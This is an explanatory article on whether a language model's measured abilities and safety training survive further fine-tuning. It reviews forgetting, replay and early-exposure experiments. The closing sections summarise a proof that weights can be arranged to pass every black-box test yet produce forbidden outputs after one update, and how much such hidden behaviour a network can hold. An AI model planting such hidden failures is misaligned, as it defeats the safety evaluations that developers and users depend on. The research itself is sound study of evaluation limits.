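# Testing whether what a language model has learned survives further training

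## What a held-out score measures and what happens to a model afterwards

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting it piece by piece. What it can do depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers measure what a model can do by giving it test items that they kept out of the training data, and its performance on those items is its *held-out score*. If the items were in the training data, the model could score well by memorising the answers, even if it had no skill at all. A held-out score is evidence about one set of weights and one kind of test item, but many models' weights soon change because the developer trains the model again, or publishes it and other people do.

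### How developers build a model

The first stage of training is pretraining. The developer feeds the model an enormous body of text, and for each token (a word or a fragment of one), training raises the probability that the model assigns to it, given the tokens before it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) credits this stage with broad world knowledge but notes that it does not make a model follow instructions. In the simplest recipe, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. It applies the same calculation to curated pairs of instructions and responses, training the model to reproduce the responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a checking program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Many developers also use preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses.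 Post-training is the name for everything after pretraining that turns the raw model into a usable one.

Developers now often add midtraining between pretraining and post-training. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) uses it for a phase, shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, that mixes specialised material such as code or mathematics with general text. If the mix contains no general text, the paper calls the phase continued pretraining instead. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual targets of midtraining as mathematics, coding, reasoning and handling long documents.

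Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a well-documented example because the institute released the data and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for every stage. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, midtraining on 100 billion, and an extension to longer documents on another 50 or 100 billion, depending on model size. SFT, preference tuning and RL followed. For the larger "thinking" model, the first three stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine. The team evaluated the result on day 56, then extended the RL stage and released a stronger version as Olmo 3.1.

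Stages can also repeat. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL post-training, describes the training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as SFT, then RL, then SFT on the RL model's best outputs, then RL again. A score from the end of the first RL stage would describe an intermediate model rather than the final one.

### What an update does to the weights

All these stages change the model by the same basic operation. The training program measures the model's error on a batch of examples, called the loss, and works out the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the weights would raise that loss fastest. Then it moves the weights a little the other way:

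$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \,\nabla J_T(\theta_k)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $J_T$ for the loss on the new task and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The same weights take part in many abilities, such as arithmetic and French, so a step that improves one will usually make the others better or worse.

Liu and colleagues write down how much worse it can get. Let $J_P$ be the loss on the older material. If that loss is smooth, in the sense that its gradient changes no faster than some constant $L_P$ allows, one step on the new task changes it by at most

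$$-\eta\,\langle \nabla J_P, \nabla J_T\rangle + \frac{L_P\,\eta^2}{2}\,\lVert \nabla J_T\rVert^2$$

The inner product in angle brackets measures how far the two gradients agree. When they point the same way, the first term is negative and training on the new task tends to help the old one. When they conflict, the first term is positive and the old loss can rise. The second term is never negative and grows with the square of the learning rate. Together, the terms give an upper bound on how much a step can raise the old loss, not a prediction of how much it will. Ordinary fine-tuning follows only $\nabla J_T$ and never checks $J_P$, so it does not detect when the gradients conflict.

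Much adaptation uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a less resource-intensive variant of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the adapter might consist of two thin matrices, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, whose product is added to the original. Training then adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Keeping the original weights fixed protects the old model only in that removing the adapter restores it. While the adapter is in place, the model computes with the sum and can lose old abilities just as it can in full fine-tuning.

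### Scores before and after

*Handoff* is the moment when a training stage ends and someone scores the model, before any further training. A *later stage* is any training after handoff, whether or not it concerns the ability being tested. The *immediate score* is the score at handoff, and the *retained score* is the score on the same test after a later stage. For example, if a model correctly answers 80 of 100 held-out chemistry questions at handoff, and 60 of the same 100 after a company has trained it on customer-service transcripts, its immediate score is 80 and its retained score is 60.

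Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, define the pair in the same way but use loss, where lower is better:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{im}} = \mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{post}}; \mathcal{D}_{\text{post}}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}} = \mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{ft}}; \mathcal{D}_{\text{post}})$$

The immediate and retained scores use the same held-out data $\mathcal{D}_{\text{post}}$ but different weights. The immediate score uses $\theta_{\text{post}}$, the weights at handoff, and the retained score uses $\theta_{\text{ft}}$, the weights after someone has fine-tuned the model for another purpose. *Durability* is how much of an ability or behaviour remains after a stated later stage. The stage must be stated because an ability might survive a day of training on legal documents but not a week of training on computer code. Durability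 can't be inferred from the immediate score alone, because models with equal immediate scores can end up with different retained scores.

### Failing on new inputs and failing after new training

A model with a good held-out score may still do badly on inputs that differ from the test set, even without further training. People who warn that "benchmarks mislead" often mean this failure, rather than the loss of what a model has learned when it is trained further.

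In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, Fetterman (2026) tested how well language models tell malicious PowerShell scripts from harmless ones. PowerShell is a scripting language that both system administrators and attackers use on Windows machines. Fetterman, a researcher at Cisco Talos, compared a general model from Meta's Llama family with Foundation-Sec, a related model with additional training on cybersecurity material. On matched pairs of ordinary scripts, Foundation-Sec scored 100% and Llama 95.3%. The difference came from harmless scripts that Llama had flagged as malicious. Fetterman then took malicious scripts that the classifier had labeled correctly and rewrote their commands without changing what they do. Foundation-Sec missed 19 of the 153 rewritten scripts, while Llama missed none.

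The misses clustered in a handful of rewriting methods. Fetterman presents them as localised counterexamples, not as an estimate of how often such a classifier would fail in use. They were also hard to fix. According to Cisco's own summary, an instruction to judge each script by its overall purpose fixed one group of misses but created or enlarged others.

Foundation-Sec had no further training between the two tests, so they don't measure durability, which requires giving a model the same test before and after more training. The PowerShell figures are also weak evidence that the earlier security training harmed the model's handling of rewritten scripts, because the Llama model in the comparison is not an earlier version of Foundation-Sec. Both came from the Llama base model, but Foundation-Sec received its own instruction tuning and the other model received Meta's.

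### Catastrophic forgetting and replay

The loss of old abilities through new training is much older than language models. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network the 17 "ones" sums (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9), then trained it on the corresponding "twos". *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that within five rounds of the new sums, correct answers on the old ones had fallen from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later they were at 1%, and after 15 rounds the network got none right. The effect is called catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting, because people who learn a second list of word pairs lose the first only gradually. French traces it to the network's single set of shared weights, which also lets it generalise. The collapse is a poor guide to the size of the problem in a modern model, because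 pretraining covers a very broad sample of material, and Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington had shown by the 1990s that the interference disappeared in highly regular domains if the network first trained on a broad sample of the domain.

The standard remedy is replay, in which the developer mixes some earlier or general data into the new training. Each step then follows a blend of $\nabla J_T$ and $\nabla J_P$, so part of the update works directly to keep the old loss down. Liu and colleagues tested a similar method on small models, with 70 and 160 million weights. After fine-tuning, models that had trained on code or mathematics mixed with general web text did better on both the target task and general text than models that had switched entirely to the specialised data. The two groups also started on the specialised data at different points in training, so the mixture may not explain the whole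 difference. Replay requires the old data or a decent substitute, and the developers of most open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, do not publish their training data.

### Who trains the model next

A model's developer is often only the first of many to train it. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) treats adapting somebody else's finished model as the common case, and public records support this. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked fine-tuned models and LoRA adapters on Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing models. By February 2026, 69% of the new ones were based on a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Alibaba says there are more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Constellation Research quotes a much lower figure from Hugging Face, 151,448, with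 180 to 210 more appearing every day. The counting rules evidently differ. Some derivatives are compressed copies that involve no new training, but neither count includes models that companies download and train on their own servers.

Whoever ran the original evaluation will rarely see these models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a developer runs safety tests on one specific model, others produce derivatives that might not have passed, and no mechanism exists to evaluate those derivatives before people use them. A company that sells fine-tuning through its own servers can detect a harmful change and withdraw access, but nobody can do this once the weights are public. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that a model's documentation state that its safety properties hold only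 for that release and that anyone who fine-tunes it must supply new evaluations. This would put the duty on whoever fine-tunes the model, who may not know that anything needs testing. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, think most well-meaning developers are unaware that fine-tuning on harmless data can remove a model's safety training.

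Someone who tests a model after training it further can still miss the loss of an ability. Thede and colleagues, most of them at Thomson Reuters, trained an 80-billion-weight Qwen model further on legal data. Its score rose by 0.4% on a standard knowledge benchmark and by 0.7% on an instruction-following benchmark, and many teams would have stopped testing there. But its robustness across languages had dropped by 16.4%. Qwen's developers could truthfully have said that their model was robust across languages, but a law firm serving clients in several languages would have been wrong to rely on that claim after the legal training. This raises the question of which tests someone should run, and after what further training, before saying that a model "has" an ability.

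## Training recipes that score the same and later diverge

To find out whether models with equal held-out scores differ in durability, researchers have to give them the same further training and test them again. Feng and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a controlled comparison of this kind in May 2026. Their models differed mainly in how early in training they were first given material for the ability being tested.

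### Three stages of training

The researchers trained small language models from scratch, with 135 million weights in the main experiments and about a billion in a follow-up. This let them choose the pretraining data, which is already fixed in a downloaded model. Stage 1 was pretraining on roughly 10 billion tokens (20 billion for the larger models) of C4, a large collection of web text. In stage 2, post-training, the model learned the target ability from a dataset of at most 300 million tokens. Stage 3 was ordinary SFT, on 200 million tokens in the 135-million-weight experiments, and simulated a later user adapting the model for something else.

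Stages 2 and 3 used three datasets: MusicPile (text about music), ChemPile (text about chemistry) and FLAN (instructions with responses). The four pairings were music then chemistry, music then instructions, instructions then chemistry, and instructions then music. Stage 2 therefore targeted either knowledge of a subject or a general behaviour, and stage 3 trained on something unrelated.

Besides the immediate loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{im}}$ and the retained loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}}$, the researchers tracked how well the model learned the new task:

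$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}} = \mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{ft}}; \mathcal{D}_{\text{ft}})$$

This downstream loss uses the final weights and held-out data from stage 3. A fourth quantity, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}$, is the final model's loss on held-out web text. Each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over tokens. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of 11% for the correct token, and a loss of 1.4 to 25%. The music losses in the central experiment are roughly in that range.

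### Equal at handoff, unequal after chemistry

In the central experiment, the model learned music and then chemistry. The researchers varied $\lambda$, the share of the music data that they also mixed into pretraining, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. They call this mixing *early exposure*. At $\lambda = 1$, the model trains on the whole music dataset once, scattered among web pages, before post-training starts. At that setting, music makes up 300 million of about 9 billion pretraining tokens, or about 3%. The researchers also ran the experiment with 150 million and 30 million tokens of music.

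Post-training then used the full music dataset for every value of $\lambda$ and continued until the held-out music loss stopped improving. The immediate loss hardly changed with $\lambda$, so someone choosing among the five models at handoff would have had almost no reason to prefer the most durable one. After chemistry training at a fixed learning rate, the retained loss fell consistently as $\lambda$ rose, for all three dataset sizes.

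The result doesn't depend on one choice of training settings. Across a sweep of settings, the researchers paired models that differed only in whether they had early exposure to the music. In many pairs, the two models had nearly the same immediate loss, but the one with early exposure had a clearly lower retained loss.

A model with early exposure was trained on the music data one more time than a model without it, so the ability may last longer because of the extra training, regardless of when it happened.

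### The same experiment with a fixed data budget

Feng and colleagues gave every model exactly one pass over the music data, so that they could vary when a model saw the data without changing how much it saw. A share $\lambda$ went into pretraining and the remaining $1-\lambda$ into post-training, so a model with $\lambda = 0$ saw all its music in post-training and one with $\lambda = 1$ had no separate post-training.

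This time the handoff scores differed. Music loss at handoff was lowest when all the music came in post-training ($\lambda = 0$), just before the test, and it rose as more of the music moved into pretraining. After the chemistry training, the $\lambda = 0$ recipe no longer had the lowest music loss. A developer who picks the recipe with the best handoff score would therefore give up some durability.

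The best value of $\lambda$ is less clear. The paper reports that an intermediate value works best. But *Learning to Remember* (Feng, 2026), the undergraduate thesis from which the paper grew, also reports that the retained loss fell consistently as $\lambda$ increased, which would make $\lambda = 1$ the best choice for retention. In both accounts, some early exposure is better than none.

### Comparing frontiers instead of checkpoints

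The experiments so far used only one learning rate for the chemistry stage, which can be misleading. Fine-tuning at a very low learning rate preserves nearly all of the model's musical ability but teaches it very little chemistry. Suppose recipe A ends with a music loss of 1.6 and a chemistry loss of 2.7, while recipe B ends with 1.5 and 3.0. B has kept more music but learned less chemistry, and A might have reached the same losses as B with a lower learning rate. The music loss alone therefore doesn't show whether the musical ability is durable or the chemistry training was weak.

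Feng and colleagues therefore trained each recipe many times. At the smaller scale, they tried five learning rates and three batch sizes in post-training, then fine-tuned every resulting model at a range of learning rates. They plotted each final model's downstream loss against its retained loss and kept only the models that no other model from the same recipe beat on both. These models form the recipe's frontier, the best trade-offs it can reach. One recipe is more durable than another if its frontier has a lower retained loss at the same downstream loss.

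At 135 million weights, early exposure improved the frontier in all four pairings. It also improved a second frontier, between loss on general web text and retained loss, so the better retention did not come with worse general ability. The recipes also ranked in the same order regardless of how long the chemistry or instruction training lasted. In a test with the larger models, this order appeared within the first 6% of stage 3 and remained until the end.

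With a billion weights, the results are more mixed, and the benefit of early exposure evidently depends on the data. Early exposure helped in both pairings that began with music. When the models learned instructions from FLAN and then chemistry, early exposure made no noticeable difference to the trade-off between the retained and downstream losses, although Feng had earlier reported a gain there. The researchers then tried a more modern instruction dataset, Tülu 3, followed by music, and early exposure helped again.

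A separate study, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), supports sweeping learning rates. It found that well-chosen settings gave similar gains on a new task with little or no forgetting, including on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. If someone tests two recipes at one badly chosen learning rate, much of the forgetting may come from that rate and would not appear at a better one.

### What dropout and replay add

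Few developers can afford to repeat pretraining for one ability, so Feng and colleagues also tested two changes to post-training alone. Dropout switches off a random fraction of the network's internal signals at each training step, here 2% or 5%, so that the model cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Their version of replay mixed general web text, usually 1%, into the music training. They applied both methods before handoff, whereas the more familiar kind of replay is used during the later stage to protect an old ability.

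In the smaller models, each method improved the frontier when combined with early exposure. In the larger models, dropout still helped, but replay alone made almost no difference to the retained loss, even at 10%. Combining early exposure, dropout and replay gave the best trade-off between music and the new task. However, many of the larger models that used dropout became worse at general web text. The researchers attribute this to a poorly tuned dropout rate, which is plausible but untested.

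Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, report a result that may help explain why replay had so little effect. In models with 150 million weights, replaying general data helped a model learn a new domain when the first part of training contained no data from that domain. Replay no longer helped when 75% of the domain data had already appeared there. They measured performance on the new domain immediately after training on it, so they didn't directly test durability. Their result also doesn't explain why replay had little effect on the billion-weight models without early exposure.

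### A linear model of why timing matters

Feng and colleagues explain why a small change to pretraining can still matter two stages later, using a model simple enough to solve by hand. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) had used much the same model to study the effect of very long pretraining.

The network multiplies its input $x$ by two matrices in turn, so its output is $W_1W_2x$. Each of the three tasks asks it to reproduce some matrix $A$. The theory assumes that the three task matrices share the same directions and differ only in how strongly they stretch the input along each one. With coordinates that match those directions, the whole network reduces to a list of strengths, one per direction, and each strength changes independently of the others. The researchers call these strengths *features* and divide them into three groups:

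- An invariant feature has the same target strength in all three tasks. Basic grammar might be an example.
- An inconsistent feature matters in all three tasks, but its target in post-training differs from its targets in pretraining and fine-tuning.
- A specialised feature matters only in post-training. The inputs in ordinary pretraining and in fine-tuning have no component along its direction.

Pretraining from very small starting weights learns the strongest features first. Without early exposure, the data never touch the specialised features, so pretraining leaves them at zero. Early exposure gives them some strength. If a share $\alpha$ of the pretraining mix is post-training data, and the specialised target is $\beta$, the feature acts during pretraining like one of strength $\alpha\beta$. The network learns it ahead of an inconsistent feature if

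$$\alpha\beta > (1-\alpha)\,\sigma_{\text{pre}} + \alpha\,\sigma_{\text{post}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{post}}$ are the inconsistent feature's targets in pretraining and post-training. (This $\alpha$ is a share of the pretraining text. In the experiments it was at most about 3%, even when $\lambda$ was 1.)

The next step explains why post-training cannot easily supply a missing feature. Each strength is a product $ab$, with one factor from each matrix. If the target is $t$, the gradients of the squared error are

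$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a}(ab-t)^2 = 2(ab-t)\,b, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial b}(ab-t)^2 = 2(ab-t)\,a$$

Each factor's gradient is multiplied by the other factor, so when both factors are zero, both gradients are zero and training cannot change the feature, however large the error. Post-training then has to reduce the loss using the features that already exist, and of those, only the inconsistent ones can still change.

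Fine-tuning moves the inconsistent features towards its own targets, which undoes what post-training did to them. The fine-tuning inputs have no component along the specialised directions, so they produce no gradient there, and whatever the model stored there survives. The theorem is that the rise in post-training loss, $\Delta = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{im}}$, is larger without early exposure.

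### A numerical version

Consider a network with one feature of each kind. The invariant target is always 2. The inconsistent target is 0.1 in pretraining, 1 in post-training and 0.2 in fine-tuning. The specialised target is 1.2 in post-training, and the other two tasks do not involve that direction. Half of the mixed model's pretraining data comes from post-training, a much larger share than in the experiments, chosen to simplify the arithmetic.

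Suppose pretraining lasts long enough to learn two features. The unmixed model learns the invariant and inconsistent features. In the mixed model, the effective strength is $0.5 \times 1.2 = 0.60$ for the specialised feature and $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.55$ for the inconsistent one, so it learns the invariant and specialised features and leaves the inconsistent one at zero. Post-training and fine-tuning then give the following strengths.

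| | Invariant | Inconsistent | Specialised | Error on the post-training task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training target | 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Unmixed, at handoff | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.44 |
| Unmixed, after fine-tuning | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.08 |
| Mixed, at handoff | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Mixed, after fine-tuning | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.00 |

The error is the sum of squared distances from the post-training targets. The unmixed model's error starts at $1.2^2 = 1.44$ and rises by $(1 - 0.2)^2 = 0.64$, because fine-tuning lowers the inconsistent feature from 1 to 0.2. The mixed model's error stays the same.

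The theory explains the difference in forgetting, but not the most striking observation, that the two models scored almost the same at handoff. In the example, their errors at handoff differ, and they always will under the theory's conditions. The inequality above requires $\beta$ to exceed $\sigma_{\text{post}}$, so the unmixed model, which lacks the specialised feature, has the larger error.

The result also depends on when pretraining stops. If the mixed model had time to learn all three features, it would reach zero error at handoff. Fine-tuning would then add 0.64, the same amount of forgetting as in the unmixed model, though the mixed model would still end with the lower error (0.64 against 2.08).

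Treating a feature as exactly zero is also an idealisation, because real weights start small but nonzero. A small feature grows at a rate proportional to its size. With a learning rate of 0.01, a specialised feature that begins at 0.60 comes within 5% of its target of 1.2 in about 60 steps, while one that begins at a millionth takes roughly 350. Long post-training could therefore create a feature that pretraining had missed, and in the central experiment post-training ran until it stopped helping.

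The paper's formal statement also has a technical problem. Its appendix requires $\beta$ to be less than half the gap between the inconsistent feature's targets, which contradicts the requirement that $\beta$ exceed $\sigma_{\text{post}}$. The conclusion still holds without the upper limit on $\beta$, as long as post-training brings the features close enough to their targets. Feng describes the theory as a mechanistic illustration rather than a proof about modern language models, which seems right.

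### Does real training separate abilities this way?

The protection depends mainly on the assumption that later training does not affect the directions where the ability is stored. Springer and colleagues drop that assumption and, using nearly the same equations, conclude that learning more during pretraining makes forgetting worse. In their version, fine-tuning inputs have components along every direction, so fine-tuning can disturb each additional feature that pretraining learns.

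They found signs of this in real models. OLMo-1B improved steadily during pretraining. But after instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 3% worse on an instruction-following test and about 2% worse on a set of science questions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The effect did not appear in 7-billion-weight OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. These comparisons used checkpoints from different points in the learning-rate schedule of a single pretraining run. The researchers also saw the effect in much smaller models that they trained without this complication.

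Early exposure to the right data and longer pretraining on general data are different treatments, so the two papers can both be correct. But they contradict any simple rule that an ability is safer the more the model has learned. In both theories, the ability's survival depends on how far the later data overlap with the features that support it. Feng leaves open what happens when the two datasets are closely related or conflict. This is common in practice, since a company that fine-tunes a coding model usually does so on more code.

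There is less evidence from inside trained networks, and it complicates the idea that mixing data early keeps abilities separate. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained tiny two-layer transformers on two conflicting tasks, copying either the first or the last symbol of a string. One group saw the tasks in equal proportions throughout, while the other started with a 90 to 10 mix that gradually became equal. When the researchers disabled part of the second layer, the staggered group's accuracy fell to 2% on one task and stayed at 99% on the other. In the evenly mixed group, accuracy on both tasks fell to around half. The staggered models handled the tasks in largely separate circuits, and later training them to refuse one task affected the other less than it did in the evenly mixed models.

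The copying experiment does not refute Feng and colleagues, because their pretraining mix was far from even. They included a few per cent of music and then trained on music alone, which is itself a staggered schedule. The experiment does give reason to doubt that early mixing separates abilities regardless of the proportions. However, it tested how selectively a model learns to refuse, not how long an ability lasts.

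### How far the result reaches

Most of the controlled evidence comes from models with 135 million weights, thousands of times smaller than leading systems. The billion-weight experiments support it, with the exception already described. Feng and colleagues also took the public OLMo-2-7B model after SFT, trained it further on chemistry, and measured the change in loss on 50,000 examples from its SFT data. Familiar examples, meaning those the base model already predicted well, were forgotten less. Among examples that the SFT model predicted equally well, loss rose about a quarter as much on the familiar ones as on the unfamiliar ones. This fits the theory, but the researchers had not controlled the model's pretraining data, so familiar text may differ from unfamiliar text in other ways that make it easier to retain.

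In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, NVIDIA tried early exposure on a larger scale, including reasoning data when it pretrained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens. The study tested whether this would increase the models' gains from later SFT and RL, but did not test whether an ability survives unrelated training.

Another limit is the use of loss instead of task accuracy. The choice is reasonable for models of this size, because their accuracy on most tasks is close to guessing, and Kotha and Liang chose loss for the same reason. But a 0.1 fall in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed number of extra correct answers. Further training also affects some tests more than others. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* found that most of the drop was in tasks where the model had to write its answer, while benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed comparatively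 stable. A gap can also appear in task accuracy. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) compared two versions of a 9-billion-weight model that both solved about 95% of test problems at handoff. After the same unrelated training, they solved 86.0% and 94.8%.

The paper uses only SFT as the later stage, and there is reason to think that RL would change the weights differently. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) compares SFT with reward-based fine-tuning in a theoretical setting where a model learns both the meaning of an answer and the style of the teacher who wrote it. If the model starts with no stylistic preference, the reward-based method doesn't give it one, while SFT moves it towards the teacher's style even when every example is correct. An ability that survives one method might therefore not survive the other. SFT scores can also mislead about how good a model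 will be after RL, but that is a separate question about what the model gains. A frontier drawn from SFT runs measures neither what RL would add nor what it would erase.

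## Why testing an unchanged model cannot guarantee how it behaves after an update

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved that no test of an unchanged model, however long, can guarantee how it behaves after an update. Two models can give the same answer to every possible input and still behave differently after the same small update. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* is about alignment, which here means that a model avoids responses its developers consider unacceptable. The proof also applies to abilities, because the unacceptable responses could include wrong answers to chemistry questions. A longer or better test might still have revealed which of the models that Feng and colleagues compared would last, because their scores at handoff were similar but not identical.

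### Static and robust alignment

Black-box testing means giving a model inputs and examining only its outputs, not its weights. Held-out scores come from this kind of testing. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be a set of forbidden input-output pairs, such as a request for help with building a bomb paired with any usable instructions. A model $f_\theta$ is *statically aligned* if it never produces a forbidden pair:

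$$f_\theta(x) \neq y \quad \text{for every } (x,y) \in \mathcal{O}$$

The other definition considers the model after one ordinary gradient step on an update set $\mathcal{V}$, which may be entirely harmless. A model is *robustly aligned* with respect to $\mathcal{V}$ if it still avoids every forbidden pair after this step, for every step size of zero or more. A step size of zero leaves the model unchanged, so a robustly aligned model is also statically aligned.

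A real fine-tuning run takes many more steps than one. Bakman and colleagues chose one step as a minimum, arguing that a model that fails after one step would not survive many. The definition is still strict, because it covers every step size, and a large enough step can break an ordinary model. In their experiments, an ordinary Mistral model with 7 billion weights broke down after a single step of size 0.001. They reply that a large step may make a model less useful but should not teach it behaviour it previously avoided.

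Static alignment does not imply robust alignment, and no black-box test can certify robust alignment, even with unlimited queries. This theorem holds for any non-empty $\mathcal{O}$ and $\mathcal{V}$, under mild conditions.

To prove the second claim, it is enough to show that two models can compute the same function when only one of them is robustly aligned. A black-box test gets identical answers from both, so it passes both or fails both. If it passes both, it wrongly passes the one that is not robustly aligned. A test that failed every model would avoid this mistake but would be useless. The hard part of the proof is showing that such a pair exists.

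### Two networks that compute the same function

A network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another computes $f(x) = w_1w_2x$. A balanced version has $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, and a lopsided version has $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$. Both return every input unchanged, so no test input can distinguish them. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) describes the general rule that multiplying one weight by a number and dividing the other by the same number leaves the error unchanged.

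The two networks respond differently to training. Let $p = w_1w_2$, and let $g$ be the slope of the loss with respect to $p$. As in Feng and colleagues' linear model, each weight's gradient is multiplied by the other weight, so one step with learning rate $\eta$ gives a new product of

$$(w_1 - \eta g w_2)(w_2 - \eta g w_1) = p - \eta g\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2) + \eta^2 g^2 p$$

For a small step, the last term is negligible, so the product changes in proportion to $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. That sum is 2 for the balanced network and 100.01 for the lopsided one, so the same training example changes the product about fifty times as much in the lopsided network.

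Suppose the update is one step on a single example with input 1 and target 1.1, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.05. Both networks start with an output of 1, so $g = -0.1$ for both. After the step, the balanced network outputs 1.01 and the lopsided one outputs 1.50, far past the target. If 1.5 were a forbidden response to the input 1, someone could make the lopsided network output exactly 1.5 after the step by changing its first weight from 10 to about 9.999 beforehand and adjusting the second to keep the starting output at 1.

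Saxe and colleagues showed that the lopsidedness also persists when the steps are very small, because $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ stays constant throughout training. The lopsided network therefore keeps moving faster than the balanced one at the same error, although both eventually reach the same target.

Language models usually train with Adam or a variant of it, which rescales each weight's gradient to make the steps similar in size. This shrinks the difference but does not remove it. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) works through the two-weight case. Adam's first step moves each weight by the same amount $\eta$, so the product changes roughly in proportion to $w_1 + w_2$, which is 2 for the balanced network and 10.1 for the lopsided one. Kim also proved that no standard optimiser keeps two such networks equivalent if they share a learning rate. A LoRA adapter is a product of two matrices,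 so the sizes of its factors also affect its updates.

### The general form of the proof

With only two weights, rescaling determines how far the output moves but not in which direction. Whole matrices remove this limit. Let the last part of a network compute $W_2W_1x$, where $x$ is what the earlier layers pass on and $W_1$ has $h$ rows, one for each hidden unit. For any invertible $h \times h$ matrix $A$,

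$$(W_2A)(A^{-1}W_1)\,x = W_2W_1x$$

The new factors give the same output as the old ones for every input, but they have different gradients. The two-weight example is a case of this, with $A = 0.1$ turning the balanced version into the lopsided one.

The proof calculates what the network outputs for some input $x_0$ after one gradient step. Let $e_i$ be the network's error on the $i$-th example in the update set, and let $\bar{x} = \sum_i e_i x_i$. With $S = AA^\top$, the new output is

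$$f^+(x_0) = f(x_0) - \eta\left[(\bar{x}^\top x_0)\,W_2SW_2^\top + (W_1\bar{x})^\top S^{-1}(W_1x_0)\right] + \eta^2\,(W_2W_1\bar{x})(\bar{x}^\top x_0)$$

The matrix $S$ appears only inside the square brackets. Whoever picks $A$ can therefore change the update's effect without changing anything a tester could observe beforehand.

The term with $S^{-1}$ makes it possible to choose the direction. It is a dot product between the hidden representations of the update data and of $x_0$, distorted by $S^{-1}$. If $W_1\bar{x} = (1,0)$ and $W_1x_0 = (1,1)$, the ordinary dot product is 1. With

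$$S^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ -2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

it becomes $1 \times 1 + (-2) \times 1 = -1$, so this part of the update now pushes the output the other way. A more extreme $S^{-1}$ can make the term as large as desired, positive or negative, while the other term in the brackets stays bounded. Some choice of $A$ therefore makes the updated network produce any chosen output for $x_0$, including a forbidden one.

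The mild conditions are that the network makes some error on the update data, that $\bar{x}$ and $x_0$ are not orthogonal, and that their hidden representations do not lie along the same line. The formal proof is narrower than the theorem's summary. It covers one step of plain gradient descent on the squared loss, which changes only the last two layers of a simple network. Bakman and colleagues say they used the squared loss for simplicity and that the argument extends to many other losses.

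The right choice of $A$ also depends on the update data. For every update set, some model fails after training on it, but it may be a different model for each set. Someone who wanted to plant a hidden failure would have to guess roughly what data the next developer will use.

### How much misbehaviour a model can hide

A second theorem by Bakman and colleagues limits the number of forbidden responses that one update can release to $h - 1$ for a hidden layer of width $h$. Each additional response adds an equation that $A$ must satisfy, and a wider layer provides more unknowns for satisfying them.

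The paper describes this as linear growth with the number of parameters, but in the proof the growth depends on the layer's width. The inputs to the layer also have to widen, because the formal conditions require the forbidden responses to involve sufficiently independent inputs. Doubling both widths roughly doubles how much the network can hide but quadruples the number of weights in $W_1$.

The researchers also measured this capacity in a Llama model with 3 billion weights, using LoRA adapters of rank 2, 4, 8 and 16 (the rank is the narrow dimension of the adapter's two matrices). They measured the maximum number of random sequences that the model could give a probability of at most 10% before an update and at least 90% after it. This number rose roughly in line with the rank. The result supports the theorem but is weaker evidence for the paper's claim that larger models can hide more,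 because the experiment varied the adapter's rank, not the model's size.

### Language models that failed after one step

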